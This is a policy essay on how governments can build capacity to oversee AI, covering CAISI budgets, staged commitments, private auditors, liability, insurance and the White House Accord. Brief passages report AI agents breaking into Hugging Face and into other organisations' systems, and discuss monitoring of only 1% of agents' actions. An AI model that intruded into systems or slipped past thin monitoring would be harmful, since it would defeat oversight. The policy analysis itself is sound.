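The models by Gans, Acemoglu and Lensman, and Koh and Sanguanmoo are about how fast AI spreads, so their results need care when applied to the timing of institutions. A ministry that postpones its testing body does not slow the spread of AI. Hospitals keep buying triage tools, and the ministry learns from their experience only if somebody records it. If anything, Acemoglu and Lensman's case for adopting AI slowly is a reason to build institutions sooner, because an authority that can make hospitals stop using a tool makes adoption easier to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that faster adoption can become the better choice if regulation can prevent misuse.

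The ministry can use Gans's distinction as it stands. Testers can learn how often a triage tool misses a stroke by running it on past cases before any hospital buys it, but they can't learn this way whether tired nurses will stop questioning its advice. To find that out, the ministry needs some hospitals to use the tool while someone watches closely. This is an inexpensive way to learn only if the hospitals can return to their old triage procedure, so they should keep it and train new nurses to use it.

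Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit works only if a regulator can see how widely a technology is being used and respond to new evidence. They leave open who should set such limits and how anyone would monitor them. A country without people who can set and monitor limits couldn't operate an adaptive one. Koh and Sanguanmoo's extension also doesn't cover how much anyone has to spend to make a technology safer, though extra time helps only if somebody uses it.

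Public institutions need rules that a regulator will want to keep. If companies expect a government to give way, they may delay their preparations, which makes the government more likely to do so. A ministry can avoid the EU's mistake of tying a duty to a date by having the duty take effect once enough assessors are accredited.

Modularity carries over quite well from firms to public bodies. A legal right of inspection, an experienced team and a set of past cases will still be useful when developers replace their models, but software written to test one product may not be.

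The freedom to abandon a project, which is important in several of these models, applies less well to governments. A company can close a failed pilot and limit its loss. A public pilot has staff, a minister who announced it and perhaps patients who believe it protects them, so closing it may look like a retreat from safety. If a ministry is unwilling to end a bad pilot, the pilot costs more than budgeted. Tewari advises firms to decide in advance which results would turn a pilot into a full system and which would end it. A ministry needs such a rule more than a firm does, and it could ask the national auditor, rather than the pilot's managers, to judge whether the conditions have been met.

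## Building public capacity before imposing rules

A government that doesn't know what AI will do can prepare to regulate it without imposing rules yet. Winter and Bullock of LawAI call this strategy "radical optionality". They want governments to hold off on detailed rules for the most advanced AI while they acquire the people, information and legal powers needed to write good rules later. The health ministry would be doing something similar if it hired testers and collected error reports but didn't yet require certificates.

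The strategy is radical because of its scale. Winter and Bullock want governments to put "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" into it. Their argument has four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring, or how society should handle them.
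3. Governments will have to oversee it in some way, because it will have military as well as civilian uses.
4. Building institutions that can govern it takes years, so governments can't wait until it exists.

### What governments would build

Winter and Bullock begin with rules that require companies to disclose information. Transparency laws, such as California's, make companies publish their safety policies, so academics and journalists can examine them. Reporting rules make companies give a government office information they wouldn't publish. The Biden administration proposed such a rule, under which developers of the most advanced systems would have reported their internal safety tests and how they protected their models from theft. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the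 details but did not oppose the idea. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

Once companies report regularly, Winter and Bullock would add audits to check whether a company's safety policies are adequate and whether it follows them. They would also strengthen protections for whistleblowers. California's law specifically protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect staff who warn the government of a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law, which matters because releasing a dangerous model may be legal. American railway workers already have similar protection when they report hazardous conditions.

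The United States would write CAISI, its federal centre for testing AI models, into law and give it more money and a wider remit. Governments would also subsidise independent evaluators and hire more experts than their current work requires. Winter and Bullock suggest a "reserve corps" of people in private companies whom the government could call on in an emergency.

They also want definitions that an agency can update, because a legislature may take many months to change a number in a statute. But an agency that can change a definition whenever it likes can't assure start-ups that the law will never apply to them. Lawmakers probably put the fixed $100 million threshold in California's vetoed 2024 bill to give that assurance, although the threshold went out of date quickly.

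The strategy also counts against some forms of deregulation, because a promise not to regulate can be as hard to reverse as a bad rule. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on states enforcing most of their AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. Winter and Bullock opposed the ban because Congress passes so few laws (27 in 2023) that it probably would not have lifted the ban or replaced the state laws with federal ones.

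### How well the assumptions hold

Winter and Bullock assume, without arguing for it, that transformative AI may arrive within ten years. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument, allows about fifteen. But the assumption is only that this is a real possibility, and AI has advanced so quickly that it is now hard to rule out.

The assumption of profound uncertainty fits the most advanced models much better than triage tools. Doctors can recognize and count missed strokes. When a harm is this well understood, a government learns less by waiting, so the health ministry could impose basic duties, such as reporting errors, long before anyone agrees on how to govern the most advanced AI.

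The White House's intervention over the British AISI's access to new models supports the claim that governments will have to get involved. Winter and Bullock warn that a government without expertise will intervene badly, and the quick reversal over AISI's access is at least consistent with their warning.

How long an institution takes to build depends on what it has to do. AISI published its first results from testing models in May 2024, thirteen months after the British government announced the taskforce that became AISI. The institute that became CAISI, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023, published the results of a joint test with AISI of an Anthropic model a year later. The National Physical Laboratory took fourteen months to launch its measurement centre. So a government can have a working team of testers in little more than a year if it pays well or builds on an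 existing organisation.

Legal powers and large expert staffs take longer to establish than a first team of testers. Researchers waited 26 months for a working procedure under the EU's Digital Services Act, and two years after the AI Act became law, the EU AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 people. The health ministry could therefore wait a little before hiring its first testers, but it should start much sooner if it wants inspectors with legal powers.

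A government also loses the option to regulate later if it doesn't maintain the institution that option depends on, and capacity can disappear faster than it grows. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, the government hired a new director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, other staff have left, and by August members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

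### Whether capacity commits a government to rules

The strategy also depends on an unlisted assumption that governments can build capacity without committing themselves to particular rules. Some of the proposed measures are already rules, since they would require companies to file reports, accept auditors and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this and reply that the burden is tiny. That is probably true of a report on tests the company has run anyway, but less true of an audit.

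Early decisions about capacity also affect which rules are practical later. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs the center, formerly CAISI, towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its experts would be well placed to help write rules on hacking, but much less help with rules on AI systems that wrongly refuse people benefits. A government that wanted those rules would have to hire other experts.

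Capacity without legal duties is also fragile. CAISI tests American companies' models under voluntary agreements, so a company can stop cooperating when the results become embarrassing. A government should therefore obtain a right to information when it hires people to read it. It can decide later what companies must do about their findings.

Building public capacity before imposing rules is still workable. Hiring a team of testers commits a government to much less than creating a licensing system, and a minister can redirect or close the team without asking every company in the industry to change its products. But a government that decides whom to hire and what to measure is already deciding which harms it expects to regulate.

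### What American capacity would cost

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has estimated what it would cost CAISI to carry out the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave it in July 2025. A "limited" CAISI, which could run basic tests and write baseline standards, would need $26 million a year. An "equipped" one, which could carry out all the tasks, would need up to $84 million a year.

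The largest item in the bigger budget is $24.6 million for developing tests and standards. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so this would pay for around seventy people. Running the tests and monitoring progress in AI would cost $13.7 million, working with industry and other countries $10.2 million, and bringing in outside expertise $3.5 million. The remaining $32 million would cover support staff, overheads, contractors and computing. IFP expects CAISI could move engineers to other work once they had built the first tests, which it says can run for many years. This may be optimistic, because new models often make old tests too easy.

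| | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| Congress's appropriation for fiscal year 2026 | up to $10m |
| IFP's figure for actual funding in 2026 | about $15m |
| House committee's bill, 2027 to 2032 | $20m |
| IFP's "limited" CAISI | $26m |
| White House request for 2027 | $27m |
| IFP's "equipped" CAISI | $84m |

IFP's figure of $15 million is the appropriation plus half of a $10 million loan that covered only 2025 and 2026. By November 2026, ABC News put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. CAISI's share of American spending on AI measurement is also small. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill* records that Congress set aside at least $55 million in 2026 for AI research at CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). IFP suggests that NIST could move some of its own money to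 CAISI without waiting for Congress.

Congress has not yet settled CAISI's funding for 2027. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously to write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it, and the committee's chairman said he would support more, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate bill. The Senate version of that bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), was still a draft on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The Democrats take over the majority in January, and *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, wants the new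 Congress to act on AI safety.

More money alone would not have prevented all of the US government's recent difficulties. According to IFP, Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking, in spring 2026, and weeks later the federal agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to it. CAISI's lack of a permanent director isn't mainly a budget problem either. An $84 million centre would be of little use to a hospital, a foreign government or a company deciding which model to buy if it published nothing.

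### Ninety-five per cent waste

Winter and Bullock write that even a 5% chance of the money not being wasted would justify the cost "a thousand times over in expectation", because so much depends on the arrival of transformative AI. Raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to $84 million would cost an extra $74 million a year. At a 5% chance of success, success would have to be worth $1.48 billion for the spending to break even, which is less than the Dutch government's bill for the childcare benefits scandal.

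For a thousandfold return, success would have to be worth about $1.5 trillion. That is possible. If a good transition to transformative AI were worth $100 trillion, the extra spending would have to improve it by 1.5%. But nobody knows how to estimate how much the spending would improve it. The argument relies on the value of the whole transition, when it should count only the small part that the spending would change.

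A finance ministry would also ask what else the money could do. If it could spend the $74 million on a health programme that reliably produces $2 of benefit for each $1, the benefit required from CAISI, if it worked, would double to $2.96 billion. Someone who sees only a 5% chance of transformative AI, and thinks CAISI would be useless without it, would need success to be worth twenty times as much, or about $59 billion.

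Even people who doubt that transformative AI is coming have little reason to think CAISI would be useless without it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face existed in July 2026, and a government could use better tests of such systems however AI develops. So there is a case for spending tens of millions of dollars on CAISI even without transformative AI. The argument for almost unlimited spending depends on transformative AI. It also applies equally well to any other project that might help with transformative AI, so a government can't use it to decide which of them to fund first.

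Winter and Bullock exclude measures likely to do more harm than good, but the remaining measures still require more than money. Experts are scarce, and each one CAISI hires is unavailable to a company's safety team or a hospital regulator. Political support is also limited, and a minister who has used it on an institution that found nothing may not get enough support to try again.

### Objections from those who want less government

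Opponents of building capacity early fear that the government will use whatever it builds. Bullock concedes that libertarians might see his plan as handing officials a hammer on the promise that they "will not start hallucinating nails". He can't rule out abuse, but expects companies to benefit in the long run, because they may prefer a government that can regulate competently if public demand for regulation suddenly surges. He and Winter add that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that a power to gather information is harder to abuse than a power to license or ban.

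There is little evidence yet of AI agencies overusing their capacity. The EU's AI Office sent formal requests within months of gaining its powers, but only after two companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems. CAISI has recently done less in public than it used to. Overuse is a more reasonable worry over a longer period, because a staffed agency has to justify its budget every year and may find it easier to cite rules than accidents that were avoided.

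A related objection is that flexible rules weaken democratic control. If an agency can redefine which models a law covers, voters have less say than if the legislature had to vote on the change. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this trade-off and would limit it by narrowing what agencies may decide. They think an unprepared government is the greater danger to democracy, because in a crisis it might take over AI development in secret.

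Winter and Bullock take the danger of abuse by governments most seriously, so they left wider emergency powers off their list. They think the US Department of War, for example, has misused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. But the same powers might be necessary in a real emergency. Winter and Bullock suggest allowing governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, though they accept that nobody has a complete solution.

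CAISI shows a milder form of the problem. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry CAISI might soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money. A reader who replied to Bullock's article pointed out that the Supreme Court had ruled in June 2026 that the president could dismiss the heads of the Federal Trade Commission at will, which makes independent expertise harder to build in other agencies too. A requirement to publish test results, with narrow exceptions for security, would protect against some of this and show outsiders when an agency had stopped working.

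Advocates of permissionless innovation go further and doubt that governments need much new capacity. Adam Thierer wrote in *Permissionless Innovation* that experiments with new technologies "should generally be permitted by default" and that problems, "if they develop at all, can be addressed later". Some officials share this attitude. When Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, gave CAISI its name in June 2025, he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", quoted in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept ditches safety in AISI rebrand*.

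Winter and Bullock agree with much of Thierer's view of the past, and blame excessive regulation for making nuclear power too expensive. But they argue that this view depends on AI never becoming powerful enough to be a weapon, since hardly anyone would let private individuals buy nuclear bombs. Even Thierer's position requires some public capacity, because governments can address problems later only if somebody notices them and knows how to address them.

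### Objections from those who want rules now

Supporters of precaution think preparing isn't enough. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The title of Walther's September 2026 article, *Tech Companies Can't Stop an AI Apocalypse Alone*, expresses a milder version of the same concern.

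Winter and Bullock reply that a ban in democracies would leave authoritarian states free to continue, and that powerful AI might also prevent catastrophes such as pandemics. They add that a ban has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so people who want one should support building capacity in the meantime. This is good tactical advice as long as building capacity doesn't compete with efforts to pass a ban. If legislators treat a new testing centre as proof that they have dealt with AI, as the researchers in North Carolina feared they would treat that state's inventories, the centre could make stricter rules less likely.

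The strongest objection to building capacity first is that it may leave governments unable to stop harms that are already happening. Suppose the health ministry's testers find that a popular tool misses one stroke in five, but nobody has the power to suspend it. The ministry has kept its options open, but patients are harmed in the meantime. American policy on advanced AI is somewhat similar. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not explained how it will monitor them.

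Winter and Bullock would allow binding rules once it is clear that they are necessary. But they don't define "clear", and companies, patients and ministers will disagree about what it means. One reader of Bullock's article thought the harder problem was "eventually deciding when the option should actually be exercised".

### A similar policy without superintelligence

People who don't expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, can still support much of this. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology. They expect the pace at which it transforms society to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast the technology improves. They want serious reform of existing institutions, which they regard as a source of stability. They also want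 society to be more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm, and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" technologies despite their enormous effects.

If organisations adapt slowly, governments may have more time before AI transforms society than Winter and Bullock fear, but public bodies will also adapt slowly. A ministry that needs years to change how it hires, buys and inspects has to start early even if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did. Kapoor and colleagues therefore give readers a reason to accept that public capacity takes a long time to build, even if those readers don't share Winter and Bullock's expectations about AI.

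The two groups would probably spend the money differently. Winter and Bullock concentrate on a few developers and a central body with experts who understand the most advanced models. Those who emphasize resilience would spend more of it on hospitals, courts and benefits offices, where people have to cope when AI goes wrong. A hospital using the triage tool, for example, might keep enough trained nurses to work without it for a week. A government that can't tell which group is right could start with what both need, such as incident reports and people who can interpret them.

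### Building in stages

One way to budget for these ideas is staged building, in which the government pays for a small institution first and decides in advance what would lead it to pay for a larger one. Winter and Bullock recommend a similar approach to rules, which they call if-then commitments. A legislature passes the rule now, but it takes effect only when a stated condition is met.

The health ministry could begin with five testers who examine triage tools and publish what they find. The next stage would be a full testing body with laboratories and inspectors, and the last would be a legal duty to have tools certified. The ministry could promise to start building the full body as soon as hospitals use AI triage for 10% of emergency patients or the testers find a tool that misses more than 5% of emergencies.

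The 10% threshold is probably too high. If use doubles every year and the full body takes two years to build, hospitals will be using AI for 40% of emergency patients when it opens. To have the body ready at 10%, the ministry would have to start at 2.5%. The ministry also needs accurate figures. If nurses ask general-purpose chatbots for advice and hospitals record only half of all AI use, the ministry will see 2.5% when the true share is already 5%, and it will start a year late.

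The condition about missed emergencies can fail through bad luck. Suppose a good tool misses 4% of emergencies and a bad one misses 6%. Whether the testers can tell them apart depends on how many past emergencies they use:

| Emergencies in each test | Chance that the good tool exceeds 5% | Chance that the bad tool does not | Chance that at least one of five good tools exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
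| 200 | 18% | 34% | 63% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

If each test included only 200 emergencies, a false alarm would probably lead the ministry to start building even if all five tools on the market were good. With 2,000, it could trust the result. The last column assumes that the testers use different records for each tool. The ministry should therefore decide how large the tests must be before it announces the condition, and collecting enough patient records may be one of the pilot's main jobs.

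Companies may also try to avoid triggering a condition. A developer could describe its product as a tool for managing queues, or tune it to the records the testers used last time. The ministry can reduce this by defining triage by what the software does in the hospital and by keeping some test records secret.

The more conditions the ministry requires before it imposes a rule, the more likely delay becomes. Suppose it will impose the duty to certify tools only once there is an agreed standard, three accredited assessors and a working appeals process. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met within three years, independently of the others, the chance that all three will be met is only 51%. Developers who dislike the duty could block it by delaying just one. The ministry could set a deadline, after which it would have to adopt a simpler interim rule or explain to parliament why it won't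 if any condition is still unmet. The EU's AI Act has a similar fallback for late standards, though it depends on someone being willing to use it.

Finally, the ministry may do nothing even when the condition is met, because money is short or an election is near. People may also disagree about whether it has been met. METR, for example, thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research, but the evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. An outside judge such as the national auditor would help here too. Parliament could set aside money for the next stage in advance, to be released when the auditor judges that the condition has been met.

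A staged plan also needs review dates, because conditions written in 2026 may make little sense in 2029. The House bill on CAISI would set one by authorising funding only until 2032, but this deadline would be weak because Congress often keeps funding programmes whose authorisations have expired. A stricter clause would end the pilot after, say, three years unless parliament voted to continue it.

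Closure clauses can also end useful institutions. If serious failures happen at a rate of 0.15 a year, as in the earlier worked model, there is a 64% chance of seeing none in three years, and at a rate of 0.05 the chance is 86%. Three years without a serious failure is therefore only slight evidence that triage tools are safe, and a parliament that closed the pilot for that reason would often be making a mistake. It should judge the pilot by whether testers found faults that developers then fixed, and whether hospitals used the results when buying tools. If not, the ministry should close the pilot, and the clause should specify who will keep its patient records and error reports so that a later team doesn't have to collect them again.

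## Whether private assessors, insurers and courts can replace public investment

The health ministry could also build nothing. As hospitals adopt triage tools, they will want evidence that the tools work, and private firms will sell it to them. If a tool harms patients, courts can make its developer pay damages, and insurers that cover developers will insist on testing. If a laboratory opens too early, investors will lose money rather than taxpayers.

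Insurers have successfully funded safety testing before. In 1893 the engineer William Merrill inspected the electrical wiring at the Chicago World's Fair for insurers. With their support he then set up the testing business that became Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark still appears on American appliances. The insurers funded it because they had to pay claims for fire damage. American car insurers later founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new cars. When it introduced a harder test in 2012, only three of the first eleven models did well, and manufacturers began to redesign their cars.

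### Private regulators under public licence

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, applied this thinking to AI in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their plan, the government sets the result it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Companies must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. A ministry might decide that triage tools may miss no more than 2% of strokes, and leave each regulator to choose its own tests and inspections. The ministry would withdraw the licence of a regulator whose customers kept exceeding that limit.

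Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the money and expertise to keep up with AI, while private regulators could attract both. Their plan would also reduce lock-in, because several regulatory methods would compete at once and a ministry could drop a bad one without changing a statute.

Dean Ball, who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, proposed a voluntary certification scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies authorised by the government would certify AI developers. In return, the developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. Ball worries that courts would otherwise make AI policy one lawsuit at a time, with unpredictable damages. If a private body became lax, the government could revoke its authority, and the developers it had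 certified would lose their protection.

Both plans still need the state. For example, a ministry that limits missed strokes to 2% has to define a missed stroke, collect figures from hospitals and notice when a private regulator is hiding bad results.

### What the British market figures show

Private assurance firms appear as AI spreads. The British technology ministry counted 524 of them in its 2024 survey, and they added about £1.01 billion of value to the economy that year. The survey suggested that this could grow to more than £6.5 billion by 2035, and a later official forecast is £18.8 billion. Reaching the lower figure would require growth of about 18% a year, and reaching the higher one about 30%.

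These forecasts estimate how large the market could become if demand grows with the use of AI and Britain removes obstacles such as buyers' poor understanding of AI risks and the shortage of standards. Removing those obstacles is partly the government's job, so the forecasts aren't evidence that the market will manage without public investment. Sales totals also don't measure quality, since they include worthless certificates as well as good ones.

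### Why an assurance market can reward poor work

Suppose a careful audit of a triage tool costs £80,000 and a superficial one costs £20,000, and both end in a certificate. A hospital manager who can't tell them apart won't pay more for a tool with the better audit, so the tool's developer has little reason to buy it. The careful auditor then has to cut corners or lose business. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that a credible audit market protects those who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't.

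Website privacy seals show how private certification can mislead the people who rely on it. Benjamin Edelman found in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) that sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known provider, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without its seal. TRUSTe checked applicants lightly, and its seal was most useful to sites that visitors had reason to doubt. A rival scheme with somewhat stricter requirements did better, so a private seal can be worth having, but visitors had no easy way to tell which of the two similar badges was more reliable.

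The company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor, as Enron did with Arthur Andersen. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Under the ordinary system, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, when the true share was 59%.

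For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The auditors in Gujarat were still private firms, so a government doesn't have to employ every assessor to get honest reports. But somebody other than the factories had to hold the money, assign the work and check it. The method also relied on readings that an engineer could repeat. A ministry could check a triage tool the same way, by running it again on past cases. Checking the most advanced models would be harder. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026),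 it is still "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

Markets tend to underfund better assessment methods. Suppose it would cost £2 million to assemble a good set of past triage cases with outcomes that doctors have confirmed. Each of the five companies selling triage tools would gain £600,000 from a test that hospitals trusted. Together they would gain £3 million, so the set is worth making, but none of them would pay for it alone, and each would prefer the others to pay. An assurance firm could build the set and keep it private, but then nobody else could check the firm's results or compare them with a rival's.

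Companies sometimes solve this problem by cooperating. The industry consortium MLCommons, for example, released AILuminate, a shared safety test for chatbots, in December 2024. Insurers can also pool the cost, as they did for crash tests. Companies and insurers are most likely to cooperate when a test makes their products look good or reduces the claims they already pay. A test that shows how many strokes triage tools miss might not do either at first.

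### When payment after harm is enough

A developer that is liable for the harm it causes has a reason to find out how to make its product safe, so the government doesn't need to know how. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four considerations for deciding when liability is better than setting rules in advance. Liability is more attractive if companies know more than the regulator about the risks. It is also cheaper to run, because courts become involved only after harm, while a regulator has to supervise everyone. But it works badly if companies can't afford to pay for the harm they cause or are likely to escape a lawsuit.

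Suppose a triage developer has a 1% chance each year of causing £1 billion of harm, and better testing would halve that chance for £2 million. Testing is worthwhile because it prevents £5 million of expected harm, and a developer that would have to pay the whole £1 billion would do it. A developer with only £50 million to lose would save just £250,000 in expected damages, so it has no financial reason to test. Even a rich developer might not test if its victims could win only a quarter of the time, because it would then save £1.25 million, which is less than the testing costs.

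Liability may be good enough for many AI failures. If a company's chatbot promises a customer a refund the company doesn't offer, the customer knows what happened, the sum is small and the company can pay. If a triage tool sends someone with obvious signs of a heart attack to a pharmacist, the harm is more serious, but the family can identify the mistake and most developers could afford the settlement.

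Statistical harm is much harder to take to court. Suppose nurses working alone would miss 4% of strokes and nurses who follow the tool miss 5%. If those 5% include every stroke the nurses would have missed anyway, the tool harmed one in five of the patients whose strokes were missed, but no patient can prove they were among those harmed. Detecting the harm requires records from many hospitals, which an ordinary patient's lawyer does not have.

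European law will soon make some claims easier. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult for the victim to prove. But disclosure won't help if the company has deleted the logs, and a judge still needs some idea of how well a competent developer would have tested the tool. Published test methods would give judges that information, so public assurance work can make liability more effective.

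Lawsuits are also slow, as the Horizon subpostmasters found, and until a court rules, other developers don't know what the law expects of them.

Shavell concluded that governments should often use both safety rules and liability. In a formal model he published the same year, safety rules can be less strict when companies also face liability, because the threat of lawsuits gives companies with enough money to pay damages a reason to do more than the minimum. The ministry could therefore set a modest testing requirement for triage tools and let liability encourage larger developers to exceed it.

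### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurance could correct one weakness of liability by providing money when a developer can't pay, and it could reward good testing with lower premiums. Some companies, such as the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), now sell insurance for AI agents and also offer a standard, in this case AIUC-1, against which auditors certify them. AIUC has more reason than most certifiers to be strict, because a bad certificate can cost it money. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new service from AIUC and the American accountants' institute that combines the certificate with an established type of security audit and retests agents every quarter.

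Other insurers cover narrower risks. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, paying out when a model does worse than its maker promised. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling cover through the Lloyd's of London market for losses caused by chatbots and other AI tools that perform badly.

Much of the industry has instead been moving to exclude AI from its coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. An ordinary policy may therefore cover a hospital for a nurse's mistake but not for the same mistake by a chatbot.

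The insurers are cautious partly because many AI failures could happen at once. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a £5 million claim in a given year. If their risks are independent, an insurer with £25 million can pay every claim in all but about one year in two thousand. If they all use the same tool with the same hidden fault, there is a 1% chance that every hospital claims and the insurer owes £500 million. The average yearly cost is £5 million either way, but the insurer needs twenty times as much capital to cover the shared fault.

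In 1957 private insurers would cover American nuclear plants for only $60 million each, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the industry's liability and promised up to $500 million of public money for each accident. Insurance for the worst AI failures might need similar support. A government that promised such support would have its own financial reason to know how well developers test their models.

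Insurers also need records of past losses to set prices. Car insurers have millions of claims a year, but a company insuring five triage tools might have only a handful. It could set a high premium to be safe or exclude the risk. A public register of serious errors would help it price the risk more accurately, but insurers can't create one alone if hospitals aren't obliged to report those errors.

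### The White House Accord

The United States has made private assessors central to its policy on the most advanced AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text.

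Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits. It must monitor its models during training and use, and ensure that they do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Finally, an independent board committee receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

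The agreement's wording limits what an assessment would tell the public. A company that reliably monitored the 1% of its agents' actions that it intended to could get a good report from an auditor who never asked whether 1% was enough. The assessment is also voluntary. The signatories acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps", but Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements.

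Desai mainly criticizes the accord for not defining who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter rules, but her criticism is right. The accord's signatories could have drawn a definition from the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 researchers and others had signed eleven days earlier. It asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose their methods and the terms of their access, do no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

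The early results vary even within one company. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Besides METR, it is working with SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic had announced a joint business group to help companies adopt Anthropic's models. This relationship is hard to reconcile with the letter's condition about other business, however carefully Accenture does the work. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

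### American proposals for a stronger private system

Other proposals would give private assessors more public support. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, sets out assurance levels for how deeply auditors should look, and calls for many more audit providers and stronger incentives for developers to use them. It also warns that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise without high standards.

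Bills in some American states would create "independent verification organisations", which resemble the private bodies in Ball's plan. The best known is California's SB 813. In its original form, the state's attorney general would have approved the organisations, and a developer they certified could have used the certificate as a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. In May 2025, the state senate's appropriations committee held that version back.

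The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes the most direct remedy for the conflict of interest. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to developers that opted in, and those developers' fees would fund the system. This closely resembles the reform that worked in Gujarat. But because participation is voluntary, a developer that expected a bad report could stay out. The PCAOB, which regulates company auditors in the United States, avoids this problem by charging compulsory fees.

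The Federation turned to private auditors partly because Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence of federal agencies and the weight courts give to their expertise. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so a president who wanted to protect a favoured company might pressure it too. Assigning auditors at random, by a published method, would make such pressure easier to detect.

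| Design | Who pays the assessor | Who approves assessors | How they get access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Companies, which must buy the service | Government | As a condition of the service |
| Verification organisations | Companies that seek certification | State government | In return for legal protection |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Left open | Left open | From developers, on secure terms |
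| Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in, through fees | The clearinghouse | From developers that opt in |
| White House Accord | The company | Nobody | From the company |

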